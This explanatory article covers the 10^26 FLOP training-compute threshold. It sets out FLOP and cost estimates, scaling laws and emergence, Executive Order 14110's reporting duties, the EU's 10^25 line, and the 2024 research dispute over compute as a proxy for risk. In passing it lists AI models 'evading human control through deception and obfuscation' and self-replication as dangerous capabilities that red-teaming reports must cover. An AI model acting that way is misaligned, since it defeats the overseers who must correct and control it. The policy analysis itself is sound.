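# The 10^26 FLOP threshold and the dispute over whether scale makes AI dangerous

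## What a compute threshold measures and what it assumes

A compute threshold is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model above which its developer takes on legal duties, such as telling a government about the model or testing it for dangerous abilities. The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set reporting duties at that level in October 2023. California's legislature used the same number in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and in SB 53, which became law in 2025. The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

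Critics have since called 10^26 arbitrary, or said that adopting it wrote a contested theory of AI progress into law, while defenders call it a workable first filter. Much of the argument is about something other than the number, and understanding it requires knowing what the number counts and what researchers have learned about scale.

### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a format much like scientific notation. Training a language model consists almost entirely of these operations. The model receives text in small pieces called tokens and predicts each next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to slightly improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of operations performed from start to finish.

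This total is easy to confuse with a speed, because chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second and the abbreviations look alike. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an NVIDIA A100, rated at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^26 would take about 530,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week.

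Chips run below their rated speed, though, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another, so developers plan on a fraction of that speed. Suppose a newer chip is rated at 10^15 operations a second and reaches 40 percent of that. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 25,000 such chips needs around 116 days, and 100,000 chips do the same number of operations in about a month.

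In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of reaching the threshold in a post titled *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed that NVIDIA's H100 chip performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, runs at 40 percent efficiency, and costs $2 an hour in bulk. At those rates, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69.4 million. He multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster problems and "general screwups", which gave $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25. His chip-hours are half the figure above because he assumed 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit numbers and about twice as fast to process. A plain count of operations counts both kinds equally. For the older A100, working in 16-bit numbers at 60 percent efficiency and 80 cents an hour, he got $119 million before any allowance for failures.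 Heim and Koessler, who assumed $1.80 an hour for an H100, also estimate about $70 million. They call that rental price rather optimistic, and their estimate leaves out staff and any computing beyond the main run.

A developer can also estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of training text, without data on the chips used. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, calculated that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, needs about six operations per parameter for every token of training text, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, for N parameters and D tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Its published total converts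 to 3.14 × 10^23. The 10^26 threshold is a little over 300 times that.

Deciding which compute to count is harder, and there is no agreed standard. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text. They skip the trial runs before it and the later fine-tuning that shapes how the model responds. Heim and Koessler want the legal count to stop there too, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent (14 percent in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model) and because other companies keep fine-tuning the same model, so the total would never be final. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, counts fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data. The choice may matter more than 1 percent suggests, because by estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, enhancements after pre-training can improve a model's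 abilities as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. The 1 percent figure was also an observation from 2024, and developers are free to use a larger share of compute for fine-tuning.

### What more compute buys

The case for regulating models by the number of operations used to train them starts from a regular pattern in how language models improve. Developers measure a model by its loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14 percent.

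Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion on text from the web. They found that the loss falls as a power of the compute C:

L(C) ∝ C^−0.05

when model size and data keep their best proportions. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same fraction, about 11 percent. The exponent is small, so halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. They saw no bend in it at the upper end, though they added that it has to flatten before the loss reaches zero.

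Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and put that floor into the formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of human text that no model could predict. The next term is the error from having too few parameters (N), and the last is the error from having too little training data (D). Since compute is about 6ND, a developer can use the same amount to train a large model on little data or a smaller one on a lot, and the formula gives a different loss for each.

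Kaplan's group had advised using extra compute mostly to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes GPT-3's large size to that advice. Hoffmann's group concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier experiments' fixed training schedule, which made runs on less data look worse than they were, and partly to the small size of most of the earlier models. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla with the same number of operations as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of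 tests, including a gain of more than 7 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed Hoffmann's data from the colours of the points in a published plot and found that Hoffmann's coefficients didn't fit, because the fitting program had stopped too early. The original formula called for about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The corrected formula gives about 20, and it still supports increasing model size and training data at the same rate.

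At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 operations trains a model of about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. With the corrected coefficients, the formula puts this model's loss at about 1.88, compared with about 1.91 for the best model at 10^25 and a floor of 1.82. These figures extrapolate far past the runs behind the fit, and sparse designs, which use only part of the network for each token, would change the sizes. Kaplan's formula, which has no floor, predicts an 11 percent drop in loss between the two legal thresholds, while this one predicts a drop of under 2 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises treating such a law as a local empirical model and not as a universal theorem, and the gap between the two predictions illustrates why.

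### What the curves leave out

Even if the formula correctly predicts that the loss falls by 0.03 between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, it doesn't predict what the second model can do that the first can't. Scaling laws generally predict only the loss on held-out text, according to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023). That loss correlates with average usefulness across many tasks, but it mostly can't be used to predict when a particular skill will appear.

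The standard example of a sudden gain in ability is arithmetic. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) collected results for GPT-3 models of different sizes on three-digit addition. Every model under 6 billion parameters got the sum right less than 1 percent of the time. Accuracy was 8 percent at 13 billion parameters and 80 percent at 175 billion, while the loss fell smoothly as the models grew. Ganguli's group, who worked at Anthropic, compared this to weather, where the average for a season is easier to forecast than the temperature on a given day. They added that harmful abilities might appear the same way, absent from small models and hard to anticipate in large ones. None of their three examples of sudden gains involved a harmful ability, and they described those skills as "relatively anodyne".

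Other researchers think the suddenness comes largely from how tasks are scored. If a task has ten steps and only a fully correct answer counts, a model that gets each step right half the time passes about one attempt in a thousand. At 90 percent per step it passes 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it passes 90 percent of the time. Steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like a sudden jump in the overall score. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) adds that the early studies had very few models, sometimes five across many orders of magnitude. It plotted many more models on four tasks reputed to show sudden jumps and found smooth S-shaped curves. Models that scored barely above chance were often enough to predict where performance would begin to rise sharply.

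This is probably some comfort to a regulator, because it suggests that a dangerous skill need not appear without warning. But the forecast requires a task that somebody has already thought of and can score, and models that already do slightly better than guessing. Pistillo and colleagues also report a reply to the scoring argument, that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes.

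### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is a conjecture about what the measured curves called scaling laws mean. Its best-known form is in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the writer Gwern Branwen. The essay holds that scale is "the secret of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and that networks will keep getting more intelligent if simple learning algorithms are applied to varied enough experience with enough compute. Branwen wrote it just after GPT-3 came out. He had expected the curves to start bending at around 100 billion parameters, and they hadn't. He was more struck that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had built into it.

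The hypothesis goes beyond the evidence in Kaplan's paper, which Branwen reproduces, in two ways. It treats falling loss as a stand-in for growing intelligence, although the curves measure only loss. It also holds that scale is nearly enough by itself, while the experiments show only that scale helps when data and model size grow together. Branwen knew about this gap, and in his essay he asks how anyone can predict what will emerge and when, but he doesn't answer.

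Many people accept the scaling curves but doubt that training compute is a reliable guide to a model's abilities. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the new models a huge advance but argues that making them bigger mostly refines abilities that small ones already show, without adding fundamentally new strengths. The addition results seem to count against that view, although a defender could use the scoring argument to say that the small models were already getting partway there. Pistillo and colleagues give two more reasons for doubt. Data may run short, since by an estimate they cite, developers will have used up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032 if datasets keep growing. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires.

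A compute threshold assumes that models above the line will be, on the whole, more capable than models below it while the law is in force. That could be true even if scale stopped producing anything new next year, so a threshold doesn't need the scaling hypothesis in Branwen's form. Heim and Koessler use "scaling hypothesis" for a milder claim, the prediction that the measured relationships will continue to hold, and a threshold does depend on that. They grant that if the relationships fail, because another method displaces deep learning or pre-training comes to matter less, compute becomes a worse guide to risk. They expect this to happen gradually.

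### Four claims behind the line

Somebody who defends a compute threshold may be relying on any or all of these:

1. More compute gives more capability.
2. More capability gives more danger.
3. Developers can count compute early, and outsiders can check the count.
4. Legal duties should fall on the few developers who can afford such runs.

They are separate claims, and a person can drop any one of them and hold on to the rest.

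Scaling laws support claim 1, that more training compute produces a more capable model, though Chinchilla showed that models trained with equal compute can differ in capability. Heim and Koessler see a practical benefit in this relationship, because a company that cuts its training compute to stay under the threshold ends up with a weaker model, at least while its methods stay the same. Someone who thinks good data and better methods matter more than compute will reject claim 1, but may still fear highly capable models, trust the FLOP count, and want the biggest companies to carry the duties. That person would naturally prefer a capability threshold, based on how a model performs in tests, or an entity-based rule, based on the company's revenue or research spending.

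Someone can accept every scaling curve, and the scaling hypothesis too, and still reject claim 2. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, say that danger depends on more than ability: it also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope when something fails. They do think that more capable models are riskier overall, partly because people will rely on them for more. But a more accurate model also makes fewer mistakes, and they admit that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. Models that use little compute can also be dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool whose users made it search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including some known chemical agents. Specialised biology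 models can need far less compute than a frontier language model, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss them.

Claim 3 is about administration. A developer knows the planned parameters and tokens before training begins, so 6ND gives an estimate in advance. A cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the data or the model. Test scores offer neither advantage, since they exist only after training and a developer may be able to adjust them. But what to include in the count is unsettled, and there are smaller difficulties too. For instance, NVIDIA's data sheet gives the H100 a speed of 3,958 trillion operations a second, which Clark had to halve because the figure assumes a shortcut that training generally can't use. The sheet doesn't explain this, and "you just have to know". Heim and Koessler reply that the largest runs grow about fourfold a year, so the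 details hardly matter. That seems right for identifying the largest runs, but it is less reassuring to a company whose run comes out at 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^26. Someone could believe that models of that size are dangerous and still not want to base a penalty on the count.

Claim 4 combines the fact that these runs are expensive with the judgement that developers who can pay for them should carry the duties. A run of a given size will not stay expensive. The computing that a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, according to figures that Heim and Koessler cite. At that pace, a $70 million run would cost under $20 million a little more than four years later. Clark guessed in 2024 that very few American companies had spent $100 million on one run, but that many companies, some of them European, had already spent more than $10 million, so the EU would end up regulating far more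 developers than it expected. The judgement rests on the view that developers who can pay for such runs can also bear the burden of regulation, and that start-ups and universities would be spared it. Someone could agree that compute tracks danger and that the count is sound, and still think that the law should target whoever misuses a model, however much the developer spent.

How much of claims 1 and 2 has to be true depends on what the law imposes on a developer who crosses the threshold. Heim and Koessler propose as a rule of thumb that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and more provisional the duty should be. If a model turns out to be harmless, a duty to notify the government will have caused its developer some paperwork, whereas a ban on release would have wasted the whole training run.

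## The 10^26 line in the 2023 executive order

### From "more powerful than GPT-4" to a number

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The signatories also wanted governments to track large pools of computing power. But they offered no way to measure whether one model was more powerful than another. Rival laboratories couldn't compare their training compute with GPT-4's either, because OpenAI had kept that figure secret.

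Four months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) described how a government might oversee the most capable models through safety standards, compulsory registration and reporting, and possibly licences. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and a law firm, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Authorship did not commit anyone to every claim. A year later one of the 24, Sara Hooker, argued that governments' use of compute thresholds was shortsighted.

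They worried that foundation models, which learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, could have abilities that threaten public safety on a large scale. They thought that no existing model had such abilities, that the next generation might, and that nobody could reliably tell in advance. They also wanted companies to know before training a model whether the rules would apply, which test scores can't show. One simple option, they wrote, was to treat any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous.

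They liked this option because it is simple and objective, because a developer can tell from its own plans whether a model will cross the line, and because anyone who can buy that much compute can probably afford to comply. They also foresaw two ways it could fail. First, better algorithms would let models below the line reach abilities that had once needed far more compute. They suggested lowering the threshold over time by a formula tied to new models' benchmark scores, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. Second, somebody could download a model from just below the line and train it past the threshold. For that, they suggested minimal requirements on the open release of models within a factor of ten or a hundred of the threshold.

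They also considered a rule without a numerical threshold. It would cover only models expected to outperform the most capable ones already shown to be safe, so it would update automatically as people tested more models. But a model with less compute may have better data or a newer algorithm, so a regulator would need sensitive technical details to judge which of two models was likely to be stronger. They found none of the approaches fully satisfying and made no definite recommendation.

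Anderljung and colleagues also proposed exempting every model below "(say)" 10^26 FLOP, to spare small and academic developers. They estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone. An exemption needs less evidence than a trigger, because it requires only the belief that models below the line are very unlikely to be dangerous. In 2023 there was some experience to support that belief. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* gives GPT-4's rumoured training compute as roughly 2 × 10^25. If the rumour was right, the line was about five times the compute of a model the public was already using. On this reading, 10^26 marks the edge of what people had tried and does not show where danger starts.

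*Frontier AI Regulation* is also the best evidence for the charge that the 10^26 threshold put the scaling hypothesis into law. A second appendix, on scaling laws, uses the term "Scaling Hypothesis" for the expectation that scale will continue to be one of the main things that determine what models can do, and predicts that scale will account for a significant part of coming progress. In Branwen's stronger version, scale is nearly enough by itself. The paper also says that scaling might matter less with time, but that the most capable models would still be the ones using vast amounts of compute. A first filter needs only that last claim, which could remain true even if scaling slowed down.

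### No official reason on record

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which included the 10^26 threshold, on 30 October 2023. The order gives no reason for the figure, and nobody in the administration appears to have published one. The closest thing to an explanation is in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, from September 2024, which reported that the people who drafted such rules acknowledged that the rules were an imperfect starting point for separating the best current systems from a more powerful next generation. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, said that by general consensus the FLOP count was "sort of the best thing we have". Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, said that the metric had emerged in good faith before the order and was already starting to become obsolete.

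The order's wording suggests that its drafters either knew *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, or worked from a common source. The paper gives four examples of dangerous abilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation, mounting unprecedented cyberattacks, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order leaves out disinformation and lists the other three in the same sequence, ending with "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The paper is therefore a likely origin for the 10^26 threshold too, but not a certain one, because several people could have independently picked the first power of ten above GPT-4's training compute.

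### A target defined by ability and found by compute

Executive orders mostly instruct government officials, but the 2023 order also placed obligations directly on private companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster considered this noteworthy, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary of its client alert. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel the companies.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order gives the three dangerous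 abilities above as examples. A model still counts if its developer has added safeguards to keep users away from those abilities.

Nobody can apply that definition to a model that doesn't exist yet. Biden therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to define the "technical conditions" that would bring a model or a computing cluster under the reporting duties, and to update them regularly. The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but had no obligation to choose compute as the test. Until Commerce acted, these interim lines applied:

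| What the line covers | Interim line | What the company had to report |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training | Training plans, ownership and protection of the model, safety test results |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | The same |
| A computing cluster | Theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second | Existence, location and total computing power |

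The definition and the interim thresholds could easily cover different models. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters takes about 5 × 10^22 operations to train, roughly 2,000 times less than the 10^26 threshold. If it turned out to be good at helping novices make nerve agents, it would meet the definition, but its developer would not have had to report it, while the developer of a harmless model above 10^26 did have to report. So critics who called the number a poor definition of danger had a point, but the order used it only to decide who had to report.

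The biological threshold is a thousand times lower to account for specialised models that, like MegaSyn, can be dangerous with little compute. Anderljung and colleagues had left narrow models out of their proposal because they thought more targeted rules would suit them better. The order covers some of these models, although one trained mostly on gene or protein sequences fits the order's own definition badly because it has hardly learned from "broad data".

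The cluster threshold corresponds to the general model threshold. Running at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. At the 40 percent efficiency that Clark assumed for NVIDIA's H100 chip, it would take about a month. A government with a list of such clusters would know where in the country someone could finish a covered training run within weeks.

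The order did not state which number format to use when rating a cluster. Suhail Doshi, the founder of the image-generation company Playground AI, put the line at 50,000 H100 chips in 16-bit numbers and 1.5 million in 32-bit numbers. His 16-bit figure uses NVIDIA's advertised speed, which assumes the shortcut that Clark had to correct for. Without that shortcut, the figure is about 100,000 chips.

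### What companies had to tell the government

The duties were ongoing and applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model. A company had to describe its current and planned training, say who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and describe the physical and digital security protecting the training and the weights. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidance on those tests.

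In the meantime, a company had to hand over the results of any red-teaming it had done on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The clause covered only tests that a company had chosen to run. This might have discouraged testing, since a company that ran no tests would have no embarrassing results to disclose. But a report from a leading laboratory with no test results would have looked odd.

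The Federal Register text doesn't support one early reading of the order, that it in effect banned open models above ten billion parameters by requiring their developers to protect the weights. Parameter count was one part of the definition and did not trigger the reporting duty by itself. Developers had to report whatever protective measures they had taken, and one who had published the weights could have reported that. The reporting section did not require a licence or give the government power to stop a training run or a release.

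In a separate provision, Biden directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with abilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Commerce was to decide which models qualified. Until it did, the provision covered any model that needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the cluster line. This provision had no lower line for biology.

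### First reactions

Some supporters thought the threshold was the most important thing in the order. Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, was pleasantly surprised that it had survived. He argued that regulators will need a compute threshold to pick out the laboratories closest to artificial general intelligence for special oversight. They can't simply wait and regulate each use, he reasoned, because a general model's abilities are hard to predict. He considered a compute line the light-touch approach. He added that no company had yet trained a model with 10^26 operations and that, going by a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, the line might not apply to any model until after 2025. David Vorick, a technology entrepreneur, wrote that FLOPs were for now a "highly valid proxy for capability", though that could change.

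Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, objected to "arbitrary limits". Understanding AI also called the threshold arbitrary, but meant more mildly that it was a stopgap until the Commerce Department wrote something better. The word can mean that no fact makes 10^26 better than 0.8 × 10^26, which is true of any cutoff on a continuous scale, such as a speed limit. It can also mean that the amount of computation has nothing to do with the danger, which is a much more serious complaint.

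Jim Fan, a researcher at NVIDIA, raised a serious objection to the compute threshold with an example. Somebody could combine an object detector with under 100 million parameters, a classifier that guesses people's ethnicity, and a robot dog with a gun, and so build a killing machine with a tiny fraction of a language model's compute. Fan concluded that governments should regulate applications, such as medical software and self-driving cars, and not the training of models. His example shows that a compute threshold misses some dangerous systems, as Anderljung and colleagues had already accepted for narrow models. It doesn't show that a very capable general model is safe, and supporters of the threshold were worried about models that anyone could put to many harmful uses once the weights were public. If the harmful application is a conversation with the model, regulating applications would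 require monitoring conversations.

Doshi thought that regulating FLOPs was the wrong strategy, and he offered at least $100,000 towards a lawsuit against any agency that tried to carry out the order. He wrote that a phone would one day have the computing power of Microsoft's cloud, and the rule would look comical. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, similarly argued that "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch". He warned that small companies without compliance departments would eventually reach the threshold, and that reporting requirements tend to grow.

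Ng's prediction depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. At the rate that Heim and Koessler cite, a $70 million run would take around 13 years to fall to $1 million, which gives Commerce plenty of time to raise the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues had argued instead that a fixed threshold should come down, because better algorithms make a run of any given size more capable. Both concerns can be right, since a fixed threshold gradually covers developers who are less able to bear the burden and also lets through more capable models. Commerce could have moved the threshold either way, but the order didn't specify which problem to put first.

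Other critics said little against compute as a measure. They worried about what the order would lead to, so a different threshold or a capability test would not have reassured any of them. Nabeel Qureshi compared the order to the review boards that approve research on human subjects, which in his view also began reasonably and then only grew stricter. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected agencies to gradually turn voluntary guidelines into back-door regulation. Brian Chau, a critic of AI regulation, was content with a limit set in FLOPs but worried about what else the government would do with a registry of models and data centres.

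Kevin Fisher, a technology founder, called the order a plan by OpenAI and a few others to have large corporations own AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* did list four people who worked at OpenAI among its 24 authors, and it warned that rules based on industry expertise could end up favouring industry. But the reporting duty would have fallen on OpenAI and a few rivals of similar size, not on smaller developers.

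Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, who favour open models, gave an early assessment of the order in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*. They doubted that a compute threshold, or any criterion fixed in advance, could identify which individual models are risky, but thought the reports might still help a government understand overall risk. Every open model at that time was well below the line, and they were relieved that the order contained no licensing or liability provisions. They noted that anyone can cheaply fine-tune an openly released model to behave very differently without having to register the result. If reporting became a burden, they expected some developers to train models just under the threshold, which would split the field into two tiers.

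Some of the confusion was about units. Vorick described the 10^23 line as a limit on integer operations, when it applied to biological models. Another commentator equated 10^26 total operations with 0.1 exaflops, a speed that about 100 H100 chips can reach. Anyone who believed that figure would have thought the rules applied to small start-ups. Nearly a year later, ABC News still described the threshold as 10^26 operations per second.

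### Europe's lower line

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks they pose. GPT-4's rumoured training compute was above that level, and ABC News reported that the threshold covered some systems already in use. No model then available had reached the American threshold. The EU's coverage of existing models fits Clark's prediction that its rules would reach more developers than expected.

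### The end of the trigger

No company released a model publicly known to exceed 10^26 operations while the order was in force. In September 2024, ABC News reported that no publicly available model met the threshold, though some companies had probably started to build one. Any reports they filed went to the Commerce Department, not the public. xAI said in early January 2025 that it had finished pre-training Grok 3, which outsiders estimate took several times 10^26 operations, but it didn't release the model until February, after the order had been revoked. Outsiders therefore have no record they could use to judge whether the threshold would have identified dangerous models or how much work the reports required.

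Also in September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that administers export controls, proposed a lasting version of the reporting rule. Companies would report every quarter if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. The bureau kept the cluster threshold at 10^20 operations a second, but raised the network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and specified that capacity should be counted "without sparsity". NVIDIA's advertised speeds rely on the sparsity shortcut, so this settled part of the ambiguity in Doshi's figures. Commerce had been able to replace the 10^26 threshold with another test for nearly a year, but chose to keep it.

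The rule was still only a proposal on 20 January 2025, when President Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. The order's 2023 trigger, which Pistillo and colleagues call the first living example of a compute threshold, had lasted less than 15 months. On 23 January Trump signed a new order on AI, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January. It directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI.

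## The researchers' dispute over the line in 2024

Researchers set out most of the arguments about 10^26 in 2024, when the number was already in use. Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, published their defence of compute thresholds in May. The longest case against thresholds was Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), published in July. Hooker ran the research laboratory of Cohere, a company that trains language models. Heim and Koessler answered her in a revised version of their paper that August. In September, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that governments should look at data instead of compute.

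### What the defenders claimed for compute

Heim and Koessler list six features that suit training compute to regulation. Only the first, that it tracks risk, is about danger. The other five are about running a law: compute is cheap to calculate, hard to cut without weakening the model, known early enough to protect the weights from theft during training, open to outside checks and proportional to cost. These five carry most of the argument, as the authors' own comparison with rival measures makes plain. They graded eleven measures by judgement, as a first pass. Six of them came out like this:

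| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Amount and quality of training data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Tests of what a model can do | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
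| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Effective compute is the compute a model would have needed to reach its performance if algorithms had never improved. Heim and Koessler think it is promising but advise regulators against using it for now, because nobody agrees on which performance to measure and publishing the figure could reveal a company's algorithmic secrets.

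The threshold's defenders call compute a "very crude proxy" and never claimed it was the best guide to danger. They call it crude because it is connected to harm through three loose correlations: compute with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else linked compute to risk, the two would correlate at about 0.5. On some tasks, the relationship between loss and ability has even reversed, with larger models doing worse, although further scaling fixed some of those cases.

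Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold to pick out models for developers and officials to examine closely. Crossing it should trigger no other requirements, except a few precautions that the developer may drop if the model turns out to be harmless. Other regulators already use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency does a thorough assessment of a contaminant only if it exceeds a set concentration. European law makes online platforms assess their risks once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU. Heim and Koessler also say that most rules on AI should ignore compute. Bias in hiring software depends on how an employer uses it, a model of any size can infringe copyright, and the law of negligence should apply whatever a model's size.

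Koessler had worked on the later stages with Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung in a June 2024 paper on risk thresholds, which the defence of compute draws on. If a model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the compute threshold requires its developer to report and test it. A capability threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through growing a pathogen, then determines which safeguards the developer needs. A risk threshold is set by the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. In principle it is the best basis for decisions, since it concerns harm directly and avoids monitoring abilities that are harmless. But there is little history to estimate from, so for now such estimates should inform decisions without settling them.

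The EU's AI Act comes close to this sequence. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line on other grounds, such as its number of users. Biden's order did not provide for designating an individual model below its threshold, though the Commerce Department could have changed the conditions for all developers.

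In a 2025 article, Pistillo and colleagues, including Heim, also call for a filter, with a mechanism for updating it. They are more open about the underlying theory. The technical half of their article is titled "Compute and the Scaling Hypothesis", and they define the hypothesis as the claim that more training compute will predictably keep producing more capable systems. They have doubts about the hypothesis but keep the threshold because, they argue, compute still gives a reasonable estimate of what a general model can do before anyone refines it. They would even let courts use compute where no statute mentions it, as a sign that a developer could have foreseen harm. This goes further than filtering, because compute would help decide who pays in a lawsuit. Heim and Koessler had written that tort law should "of course not hinge" on compute thresholds.

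### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker's evidence includes large models that lost to much smaller ones. Falcon 180B, an openly released model with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama-3 8B, Command R 35B and Gemma 27B. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters. Command R and Aya 23 are Cohere's own models. Hooker gives no scores for these pairs, but she does give averages from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models. Over two years, the average score of the best model at the time with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from 38.59 percent to 77.15 percent, and more and more of the larger models submitted scored below it.

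*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), by the Berkeley group of Gupta, Walker and colleagues, made a similar comparison with models that process images. In the RefCOCO test, a model must outline the object that a phrase describes, and its score measures how far its outline overlaps the correct one. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4.

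These comparisons use parameters, while the laws count operations. A small model can use a great deal of compute if its developer trains it on enough text, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla. Gupta and colleagues collected estimates that put Falcon at 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama-3 70B at 6.3 × 10^24. On those figures, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text as Llama-3 70B would take about 7 × 10^23. So Llama-3 8B had 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon but used only roughly five times less compute. The saving still counts in Hooker's favour, but it is much smaller than the parameter counts suggest. Both models were also well below either legal line.

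The RefCOCO result is even less relevant to the threshold. UniLSeg's developers built it to outline objects in images, while PaliGemma is a more general model. It is important that a specialised tool wins at its speciality, but the general threshold in Biden's order was for models that are useful across many kinds of task.

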